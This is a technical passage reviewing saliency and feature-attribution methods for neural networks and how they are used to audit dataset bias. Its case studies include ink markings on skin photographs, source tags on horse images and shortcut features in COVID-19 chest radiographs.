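A black image is not always a neutral baseline either. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy". They propose correcting this with a linear adjustment of the logits, which is fitted on partly blacked-out images and takes little compute. Their experiments concern methods that cover parts of the input, but integrated gradients also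 depends on unnatural images, since most points on its path are darkened copies of the original.

### The case from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method mainly with axioms, because they found that experiments could not separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty model. One axiom is sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom on the saturated function above. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. The plain gradient satisfies it, but it is violated by DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers by their own rules.

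Integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input gives scores that add up to the change in the function's output, provided the function is smooth enough along the path. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Methods that average over several paths can also have both properties. One is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, says that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

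Sarpong and Commey note that later proofs use several different lists of axioms to single out the same method, but that each proof fixes the kind of attribution method and the path in advance. The axioms also assume a baseline has already been chosen, so they don't determine whether to compare a patient's image with a tagged or an untagged one.

Integrated gradients has nevertheless exposed a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues saw that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which made atoms contribute identically if they were of the same type and had the same number of each type of bond.

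### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU. Besides the usual condition that the unit's stored value is positive, it requires the incoming derivative to be positive. If a is the unit's value and r is the derivative arriving from above, the unit passes on

r if a > 0 and r > 0, and otherwise 0

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the rule in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharp pictures of what excites units in a network's upper layers, where an older technique had failed to produce recognisable shapes. They point out that the result is not a true gradient. It shows which parts of the image excite the chosen output through units that all push it upwards.

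Guided backpropagation can hide evidence against a class because it sets negative derivatives to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. For f = ReLU(x₁) − 4·ReLU(x₂) at the point (1, 1), the gradient is (1, −4), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). Pneumonia labels were rare among the NIH radiographs, so a network could learn to lower the pneumonia logit when it detects the NIH's token. A guided backpropagation map for pneumonia could then omit the token entirely.

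### Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation has a further weakness, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, illustrate with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The guided maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. Grad-CAM is their remedy. It works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called channels, each recording where in the image some pattern appears. Let A_k(p) be the value of channel k in grid cell p, and let N be the number of cells. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class logit over each channel, then adds up the channels with those averages as weights:

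α_k = (1/N) Σ_p ∂f_c/∂A_k(p)

L(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(p))

A Grad-CAM map shows which regions of an image contain patterns that favour the class. In a test of how well maps locate objects, with one guess per image, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM were wrong for 56.5% of images, and boxes drawn from the plain gradient of the same network were wrong for 61.1%. The test does not measure how faithful the maps are.

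Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224-pixel image. The final ReLU also removes regions that count against the class, so a token that lowers the pneumonia score is missing from this map too. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, but the product is zero wherever either map is zero.

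Averaging particularly harms small features. Suppose a channel responds to a token, and its gradient is 4 in the token's cell and 0 in the other 195. The average is 4/196, or about 0.02. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this small weight, which dims the token and slightly highlights any other cell where the channel is active. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani et al., 2026) replaces the average with a weight for each position, estimated from the main pattern in the gradients, and combines layers of different resolution. On brain scans, where tumours cover a few per cent of the image, it improved one measure of localisation by 14.4% over the best of eight rival methods. The gain was smaller on everyday photographs with larger objects. Many spurious features, such as hospital tokens, are small, so the choice of layer matters when looking for them.

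### The same behaviour with different scores

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built a test in which the right outcome is clear. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and reached 98.3% accuracy. They then made a second network for the same digits with every pixel value lowered by 1. If m is the constant vector added to every image, the only change a unit in the first layer needs is a new constant:

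b₂ = b₁ − w·m

This cancels the shift exactly, so every digit produces the same internal values and the same prediction in both networks. A reliable method should therefore give both networks the same scores.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input failed because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros but passed with a black image as the baseline. The black image was set to the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moved with the shift. SmoothGrad's result matched that of the method whose scores it averaged.

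The bone-and-tag example shows why. Suppose a programmer records the tag as u₂ = x₂ − 1, so that 0 means present and −1 means absent. The logit becomes z = 2x₁ + 4u₂ + 1, and the patient without a tag still scores −2. The saliency vector is still (2, 4), but gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (1, −4). Zero now means "tag" instead of "no tag", so the programmer has unintentionally changed the baseline.

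Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the baseline should move with the data. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this as an axiom. For example, converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the scores unchanged if the input and baseline are converted too. This answers the charge that the method is inconsistent, but users must still know what their baseline means, and they can easily get this wrong. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every digit instead of a uniform shift, the black baseline also failed. They then used a shift computed from a hand-drawn cat to make the cat appear in the maps for a digit. A person would notice a cat, but an equivalent distortion in a model of sound or text would be much harder to spot.

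### When a score is no better than a guess

The shift test concerns two particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about what anyone can infer from a score, and it covers every attribution method with two properties.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baselines:

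Σ_j Φ_j(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where Φ_j is the score of feature j, and X is a baseline drawn from some distribution, which may be a single image. A method is linear if it handles separate features separately. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), the score for feature j must equal the score that the method would give to f_j alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are not complete.

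A user looks at the score of one feature for one input and has to choose between two descriptions of the model. In the case of a spurious feature, description A could be that the output stays the same when the feature moves by up to δ, and description B that it changes. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping A, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting B, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

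specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the score guarantees no improvement on guessing.

The theorem requires some of the baselines to lie outside the range of values in question. It also requires the possible models to include functions that behave as described inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks can represent such functions.

To see why the theorem holds, take the brightness v of a corner pixel, with an actual value of 0.5 and a black baseline of 0. The user wants to know whether changes of up to 0.1 affect the output. Model A ignores the pixel, so its output is 0 everywhere. Model B has this output:

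- −v for v below 0.4
- 4(v − 0.5) for v from 0.4 to 0.6
- 0.4 for v above 0.6

Brightening the pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises model B's output by 0.4 and leaves model A's unchanged. But both models output 0 at v = 0.5 and at v = 0, so completeness requires a score of zero for both.

The general proof uses the same construction. For any behaviour near the input and any score φ, one can change the function outside that range so that its value at the baseline is φ below its value at the input. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore receive the same score. If a user who sees that score answers "B" with probability h, they detect B with probability h and keep A with probability 1 − h, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

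The plain gradient is 0 for model A and 4 for model B, so it distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer to this kind of question when the change is small enough. Complete and linear methods can fail however small the change, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. In the proof, how small the change must be can depend on the model, so there is no guarantee that any particular size, such as 5% of the brightness range, is small enough for all models. Removing a whole token may well be too large a change.

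### Eight datasets

A theorem about the worst-case model doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, from different random starting points, on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit applications, chess endings, proteins and abalone. The other three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing and, in CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers against which to check the methods.

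In the first task, recourse, the user has to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, as a rejected loan applicant might want to know. In the second, the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether changing a feature makes the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparison cases.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline mattered, but integrated gradients often did little better than chance with either baseline tried. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input) sometimes did much better than chance, though not reliably. On the images, all five methods performed near chance.

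The image result is evidence against interpreting the score of a single pixel, but it is weaker evidence about whether a saliency map can help someone find a hospital token. The experimenters tested ten randomly chosen pixels per image, one at a time, and one pixel among hundreds or thousands usually has very little effect on a prediction. A token covers many neighbouring pixels, and a person who sees it in a map is responding to the whole cluster. The experiments did not test whether clusters of high scores are informative.

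The theorem proves that models like model B exist, but not that trained networks resemble them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in real data or in the training procedure could make scores more informative than the worst case. Their one result about averages covers one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, for which the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The theorem also applies to a user who knows only one feature's score on one input. Someone who compares thousands of images, or several baselines, has more information.

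### Results from 2025 and 2026

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained networks on artificial data whose labels follow from simple logical rules, so they knew which inputs carried the necessary information. Every method they tested missed some of this information in some situations. Many methods also gave positive or widely varying scores to inputs that were irrelevant to the label.

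*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with correlated features. If two features are interchangeable in the data, then any model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks them in the opposite order. A hospital's token and its style of image processing could be such a pair. One training run might produce a network that ranks the token first, and the next run a network that ranks the image processing first, so a ranking from one network is weak evidence about which cue in the data matters more.

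New versions of integrated gradients continue to appear, and most change the path or the baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several, including one that progressively blurs the image instead of darkening it and Expected Gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from the data. It also describes LibraGrad, which corrects the flow of gradients through transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce both the speckle and the dependence on a single baseline with less computation than Expected Gradients. These changes may well make scores steadier, but the theorem still applies as long as the scores remain complete and linear, because its proof already allows for a distribution of baselines.

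### Measuring the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know about a model and then find out by running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that, for ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, at least 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when those pixels change by 5%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so users cannot search a whole radiograph for an unknown bias this way.

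Once someone suspects a particular feature, measuring its effect takes little compute and doesn't require a gradient. Suppose a radiologist has a radiograph with a token and an edited copy without it. If the copy serves as the baseline for integrated gradients, completeness guarantees that the scores of the token's pixels add up to the token's exact effect on the logit for that image. Running the network once on each version and subtracting the two logits gives the same total.

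## How do you get from saliency vectors to a claim about the dataset?

A saliency vector describes how one model responds near one input, whereas dataset bias is a pattern across thousands of labelled examples. An argument from one to the other involves three claims:

- The output for this input is sensitive to a small change in a feature.
- The model relies on the feature across many inputs.
- The training data tie the feature to the label.

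A saliency vector is direct evidence only that the model's output is sensitive to certain input features. Claims about reliance and dataset bias need separate evidence, because a model can be sensitive to a feature without relying on it, and can rely on a feature even if the dataset isn't biased.

### How the claims come apart

A classifier can be very sensitive to a feature without relying on it. The earlier example had two input features, the strength of a bone finding (x₁) and the presence of a hospital's tag (x₂). Suppose its logit were z = 2x₁ + 0.05 sin(100x₂). On an untagged image, the derivative is 5 for the tag and only 2 for the finding. But the sine term stays between −0.05 and 0.05, and adding a whole tag lowers the logit by only about 0.03.

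A classifier can rely on a tag without the dataset being biased. Suppose a second hospital downloads the classifier with the original logit, z = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, and continues training it on its own radiographs, none of which has a tag. With the usual loss for two classes, the gradient for the weight of feature i is (p − y)xᵢ, where p is the predicted probability and y is the correct label, 0 or 1. Since x₂ is zero in every image, the tag's weight stays at 4 however long the training lasts, and the classifier still relies on the tag.

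In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this argument for linear models and found the same effect in deep networks. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After further training on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class, they were still sensitive to yellow circles, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not. Anyone claiming dataset bias therefore has to specify which dataset is biased. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) corrected inherited bias with fairly minor changes to the later training data. A model may also use a feature that has no connection to the label, for instance to cancel noise in another feature.

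Training data can also contain a bias that the model does not rely on. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained networks to detect one object from each of 13 pairs, varying how often the other object appeared with it. For five pairs, a nearly perfect correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data.

### The steps of an audit

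An audit that keeps the claims apart could run as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs and the output to differentiate, such as the difference between two classes' logits.
2. Compute a saliency vector for each input.
3. Aggregate the vectors, because a pattern in one image may be an accident.
4. Form a hypothesis about a feature that a person can recognise, such as "hospital tokens raise the pneumonia score".
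5. Add or remove that feature in many inputs and record how often the prediction changes.
6. Count how often the feature and the label occur together in the training data.

Whether the audit finds anything can depend on the choice of inputs. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on training photographs of sheep but not on photographs of cows. The network then mistook many sheep without a square for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, because the test image had no square. Auditors who looked only at the network's mistakes could easily have missed the cause, so the inputs should also include training images and correct predictions.

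Bacha and George found the red square by tracing the mistake back to the training images. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters for the test image and each training image, then compared the test image's gradient with each of the others. A training image whose gradient points in a similar direction to the test image's has a strong influence on the prediction. They then differentiated that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels, and the resulting map highlighted the square.

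Step 4 depends on a person seeing the pattern, and people often overlook a bias that they aren't expecting.

### Aggregating the vectors

If each input feature means the same thing in every example, as a laboratory value does, the obvious summary is its mean gradient:

μᵢ = (1/n) Σₓ ∂f/∂xᵢ

Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in this mean, as they could for the petal sizes of the irises. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) also defines the mean absolute derivative and the mean squared derivative, which avoid cancellation but don't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

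A theorem in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) connects derivatives to a feature's overall influence. Suppose the features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the absolute derivative for feature i always lies between c and C. Let V be the variance of the output, and let Sᵢ be the share of that variance that involves feature i, alone or in combination with others. Then

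c²/(12V) ≤ Sᵢ ≤ C²/(12V)

For z = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, with the tag treated as a strength between 0 and 1, V is (2² + 4²)/12, or 5/3. Both c and C are 4 for the tag, so its share is exactly 80%. In the sine example, C is 5 and V is about 0.33, so the upper bound is above 6, which is useless because no share can exceed 1. The tag's true share there is 0.4%. Large derivatives therefore can't establish a large influence, although small derivatives everywhere can rule one out. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) prove an upper bound based on the mean squared derivative for a broad class of other distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*. For images, these results are only a guide, because an audit usually has derivatives only at the inputs it examined and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

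Averaging pixel by pixel makes little sense for photographs, because the same pixel position shows different things in different images. If someone has marked the suspected feature in each image, the auditor can instead measure the saliency inside the marked region A. One measure is the mean score of its pixels. Another is the share of the image's most salient pixels, say the top 2%, that fall inside A. This share doesn't depend on the scale of the map, but larger regions contain more of the top pixels by chance. A region that covers a tenth of the image would contain about a tenth of them.

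A high score in the region does not indicate which label the feature favours. A network might respond to ink in every photograph of skin only to distinguish it from the lesion. Comparing scores across classes helps, because a feature that the network uses as evidence for one diagnosis should have different scores for different diagnoses. Clustering the maps has also uncovered several biases that nobody had marked beforehand.

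### Testing reliance and counting labels

Plumb and colleagues demonstrate the last two steps on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. In one photograph of a tennis player, the network missed the racket when the researchers hid the person, and still predicted a racket when they hid the racket instead, although the saliency map had suggested that the network detected the racket without using the person. Hiding the people changed the racket prediction in 63% of the photographs that contained both a person and a racket.

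The network might have been reacting to the grey boxes used to hide objects. Across about 2,700 pairs of objects, however, hiding one changed the prediction for the other only 10% of the time on average, and the rate reached 40% for just 29 pairs. The result for rackets also held in unedited photographs, where the network detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they were not. This comparison avoids grey boxes, but a racket that nobody is holding may be harder to see for other reasons.

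In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) make the second kind of comparison without needing anyone to outline the spurious feature. They pick units near the end of a network that contribute strongly to a class, and differentiate each unit with respect to the pixels to see which feature it responds to. A person then decides whether that feature is a real part of the class. Flowers, for example, are relevant to daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. They then sort the class's images by the values of its spurious units, which for otters puts images in water at one end and images on land at the other. The difference in accuracy between the two ends measures how much the network relies on the spurious feature.

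For the final step, Plumb and colleagues compare how often the spurious object appears alongside the main one with how often it appears overall:

(P(spurious | main) − P(spurious)) / P(spurious)

People appear in 99% of the COCO training images with a tennis racket and in 54% of all the images, a relative difference of (0.99 − 0.54)/0.54, or 0.83. People and rackets are therefore associated in the data. But the network also relied on people to detect toothbrushes, for which the relative difference is −0.01. That reliance may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, or the count may be too crude, since it doesn't distinguish a person somewhere in the image from a face close to the camera.

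### Ink on skin photographs

Doctors often mark a skin lesion with ink before a biopsy. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure the effect of this ink across a whole dataset. It used 12,563 photographs in seven diagnostic classes and a separate network to identify the inked pixels.

Researchers trained the same type of network on three versions of a set of skin photographs. In the original version, ink appeared in 48% of the photographs of moles, 58% of those of melanomas and 76% of those of actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage. In the balanced version, ink appeared in 66% of the photographs in each class, and in the third version it appeared in every photograph. If saliency tracks dataset bias, the saliency scores for ink should differ most between classes in the network trained on the original version.

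Pfau and colleagues scored the pixels in two ways. The first, a variant of gradient times input, uses input gradients and drops a pixel's score for one class if the pixel counts more for another. The second, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at a layer inside the network. When they averaged the scores over the inked pixels, the differences between classes were largest for the original data, as expected. But balancing the data reduced the variance between classes only from 0.007 to 0.003, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). When they instead measured the share of the top 2% of pixels that fell on ink, Grad-CAM still tracked the bias but the input-gradient method did not.

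Their stronger evidence of reliance comes from changing the images. They replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The network trained on the original data kept its prediction for 52% of the photographs, even though the lesion was gone. The network trained on balanced data switched to the catch-all class "Other" for 79% of them. A later article, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, cites separate work in which skin markings led a classifier to upgrade several benign moles.

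The counts do not fully explain what the network learned. Saliency on ink was consistently high for melanoma, and Pfau and colleagues think the network treated ink as evidence for it. Yet melanomas had ink less often than the average photograph. Ink was more common in photographs of melanomas (58%) than of ordinary moles (48%), but most of the other classes had it more often than melanoma did. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may simply look like dark pigment, but they did not test this. If they are right, balancing ink across the classes would not remove the whole problem.

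### A planted feature in graph networks

A graph network classifies linked items, such as research papers joined by citations. Each paper's input features record the words it contains, and the network combines these features with those of the linked papers. Averaging scores feature by feature is reasonable here because a word means the same thing in every paper.

In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) do this with integrated gradients, which are computed from input gradients. For each class, they choose ten items that the network represents as differently as possible. They compute the scores against a baseline of all zeros, average the absolute values and rank the features. The mean works much better than the median. On Cora, a set of 2,708 papers, the 20 features with the highest means preserved 79% of one network's accuracy, while the 20 with the highest medians preserved 34%. The median does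 worse because the features are words, and most words are missing from most papers, which leaves most medians close to zero.

The method was tested as an audit by planting a yes-or-no feature in about 95% of the items in a target class and 5% of the others, then training new networks. The test covered 11 combinations of dataset and network design, on six datasets with 500 to 3,703 original features. The planted feature ranked first in nine combinations and in the top three in all 11. On Cora, it stayed in the top 20 even when it was present in 60% of the target class and 40% of the rest.

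The experiment shows that GRAFT can find a strong planted bias, but it doesn't separate the network's reliance on a feature from bias in the dataset. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting the most common features in each class would also have found the planted feature. On Cora, such a count takes less than a second, while computing the scores takes about 28 seconds. They argue that only the gradients show that the network uses the feature, which is fair in principle because integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that has no effect on the output. They did not report a more demanding test, in which the planted feature is common in the class but the network ignores it.

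The planted feature also appeared in the rankings of other classes, and in three of the 11 combinations it appeared in the rankings of all four. Taking absolute values may contribute to this, because it makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it. The rankings of ordinary features can also vary between training runs. For one design on Cora, two runs typically shared about 19 of their top 20 features, but for another design on the CiteSeer papers they shared only about four. When runs differ this much, the ranking from a single network is weak evidence about the dataset, as it is when features are interchangeable.

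### Gradient probes inside the network

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* presents a method for cases where nobody has labelled, or even suspected, the spurious feature. The method differentiates the loss with respect to the activations (the values of the units) at a layer near the end of the network, rather than with respect to the input.

The method first cuts images into patches and breaks the patches' activations down into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. It then takes images that the network has misclassified and shifts their activations a one step towards the right answer, leaving the network's weights alone:

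a′ = a − d·∇ₐL

where L is the loss and d is the size of the step. Suppose the network has mistaken a waterbird on land for a landbird. The bird itself is in the picture, so what the network lacked was probably the water, and the step should switch on a "water" concept. For a landbird over water that the network called a waterbird, the step should switch the same concept off. A concept's bias score is the average of two net rates: how often the step switches it on for missed members of the class, and how often it switches it off for false members. The method flags concepts that score above 0.55.

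The researchers tested the method on networks trained with a 95% correlation between the label and a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the flagged concepts were mostly backgrounds. To test whether the network relied on these concepts, the researchers removed them from its activations instead of altering the image. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

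The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature was gender. Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. But the concepts correlated only weakly with gender, and the patches that activated them showed things like the shape of the hair, lips and eye make-up. The network evidently relied on something in these concepts that lowered accuracy on the worst group, but "gender" describes it only roughly.

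Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the digit. The flagged concepts did correlate with colour, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images the audit used. The paper attributes this drop to the same concepts also carrying information about the digits' shapes. The method also raised false alarms in networks trained on digits with no link between colour and label, flagging an average of one or two concepts that had almost no correlation with colour.

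The method needs no labels for the bias, but it does need class labels, enough misclassified images and a person to interpret the patches. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds the training images that run against a spurious correlation without using gradients with respect to the input or the activations. After training, he applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and records which predictions flip. Predictions flip far more often for images that run against the correlation, because the network has to fit them one by one, while the images that fit the correlation share a general rule. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Kumar's method produces a list of images, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

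## Which biases have been found this way in real datasets?

The best-known case concerns text on photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, statistical summaries of small patches of an image. Both recognised horses accurately. On some photographs, however, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

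The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Nobody had suspected the tag beforehand, since people rarely look through thousands of training photographs. The evidence is unusually complete because the maps highlighted the tag, removing and adding it confirmed that the classifier relied on it, and an inspection of the dataset showed that the tags were characteristic of horse pictures.

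Lapuschkin and colleagues call this kind of behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the faces of the people around him. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hiding the face tested the horse in much the same way as cutting out the tag tested the classifier.

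The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), not from the plain gradient. LRP starts with the classifier's score and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats this down to the pixels:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, and R_j is the part of the score already assigned to unit j. If a unit has been assigned 2 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The pixel scores add up to the classifier's output, so they measure contribution rather than sensitivity. In a ReLU network whose constants are all zero, however, the basic LRP rule, with each z_ij equal to a unit's value times its weight, gives exactly gradient times input. That version therefore also gives a score of zero to any pixel coded as zero, even if the pixel matters to the classification,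 although practitioners often modify the rule.

### Clustering the maps

Looking at thousands of maps one by one takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them into groups. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
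4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to decide which groups are distinct enough for a person to inspect.

For example, suppose two maps highlight a horse and two highlight a tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. Let W be the matrix of these similarities, with zeros on the diagonal, and let D be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvalues of D − W are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The large jump from the second eigenvalue to the third indicates two groups.

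Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. In one, the classifier had detected a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two both showed the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because the clustering compares where the highlights fall, and the tag's position depends on the photograph's shape. A spurious feature that appears in a different place in every picture would be harder to find this way.

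SpRAy also found a bias in the neural network, which had seemed unbiased on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the bias. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly, confirming that it relied on the padding. The bias came partly from the software that prepared the images, so someone looking only at the original photographs could not have found it.

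### COVID-19 on chest radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease on chest radiographs with high accuracy. The groups had few positive images, and typically combined a new collection of these with an older collection of negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset and trained networks on it. Most of the negatives were 112,120 NIH radiographs taken at one American hospital. All 312 positives came from an online repository of images collected from scientific publications and websites.

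The researchers suspected a bias from the start, because any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis even better than the hospital did in the pneumonia study. They did not yet know whether the networks relied on such differences, or which ones.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on outside radiographs from Valencia, Spain. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, described this as a halving of accuracy. More precisely, the AUC's margin over chance roughly halved, from 0.492 to 0.26.

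The team then trained networks on the Spanish radiographs, expecting less bias because the positives and negatives came from the same region. But the drop was even larger, from 0.995 to 0.70. The two collections still differed, since the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and they covered different periods.

The results did not support two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning irrelevant details, did not have a smaller gap. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen possible signs of COVID-19. With those labels, the performance of networks trained on the Spanish data still fell from 0.973 to 0.74 on the other dataset.

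The researchers used Expected Gradients to find out what the networks relied on, with COVID-negative training images as baselines. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, or the diaphragm. The diaphragm was the only highlighted region in one COVID-positive radiograph, and the bottom corners were the brightest areas in another.

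DeGrave and colleagues swapped the tokens between a positive and a negative radiograph. They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Radiograph | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, given the positive image's token | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
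| Positive, given the negative image's token | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |

Only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the negative image's score by more than the token did, and none lowered the positive image's score by as much. The token clearly affected both predictions, but the network would still have classified the second patient as positive, so other features must also have supported that prediction.

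The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear nearer the top of the picture in positive radiographs. The researchers copied the shoulders of a negative radiograph into its top corners, which raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77. The increase was large compared with the effect of random patches, but the predicted probability stayed below 1%. These tests show that the features can influence a prediction, but the detailed figures are for a few radiographs, so they don't show how often the features determine one.

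The team also tested the classifiers without saliency maps, by training a pair of generative networks to turn negative radiographs into convincing positives and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed tokens and altered the image borders. When the team gave the transformed radiographs to the COVID-19 classifiers, the AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the classifiers usually gave the opposite diagnosis. The generative networks had therefore changed most of what the classifiers relied on, but because they changed the lungs and the tokens together, this result does not show how much the classifiers relied on each.

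The AUC of 0.76 may itself overstate what the networks learned about the disease. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at both the original and the outside hospitals. An external test could therefore miss a network's reliance on either feature, as it could with a chest tube, if the feature is related to COVID-19 in both datasets. The difference in patient positioning did carry over from one dataset to the other.

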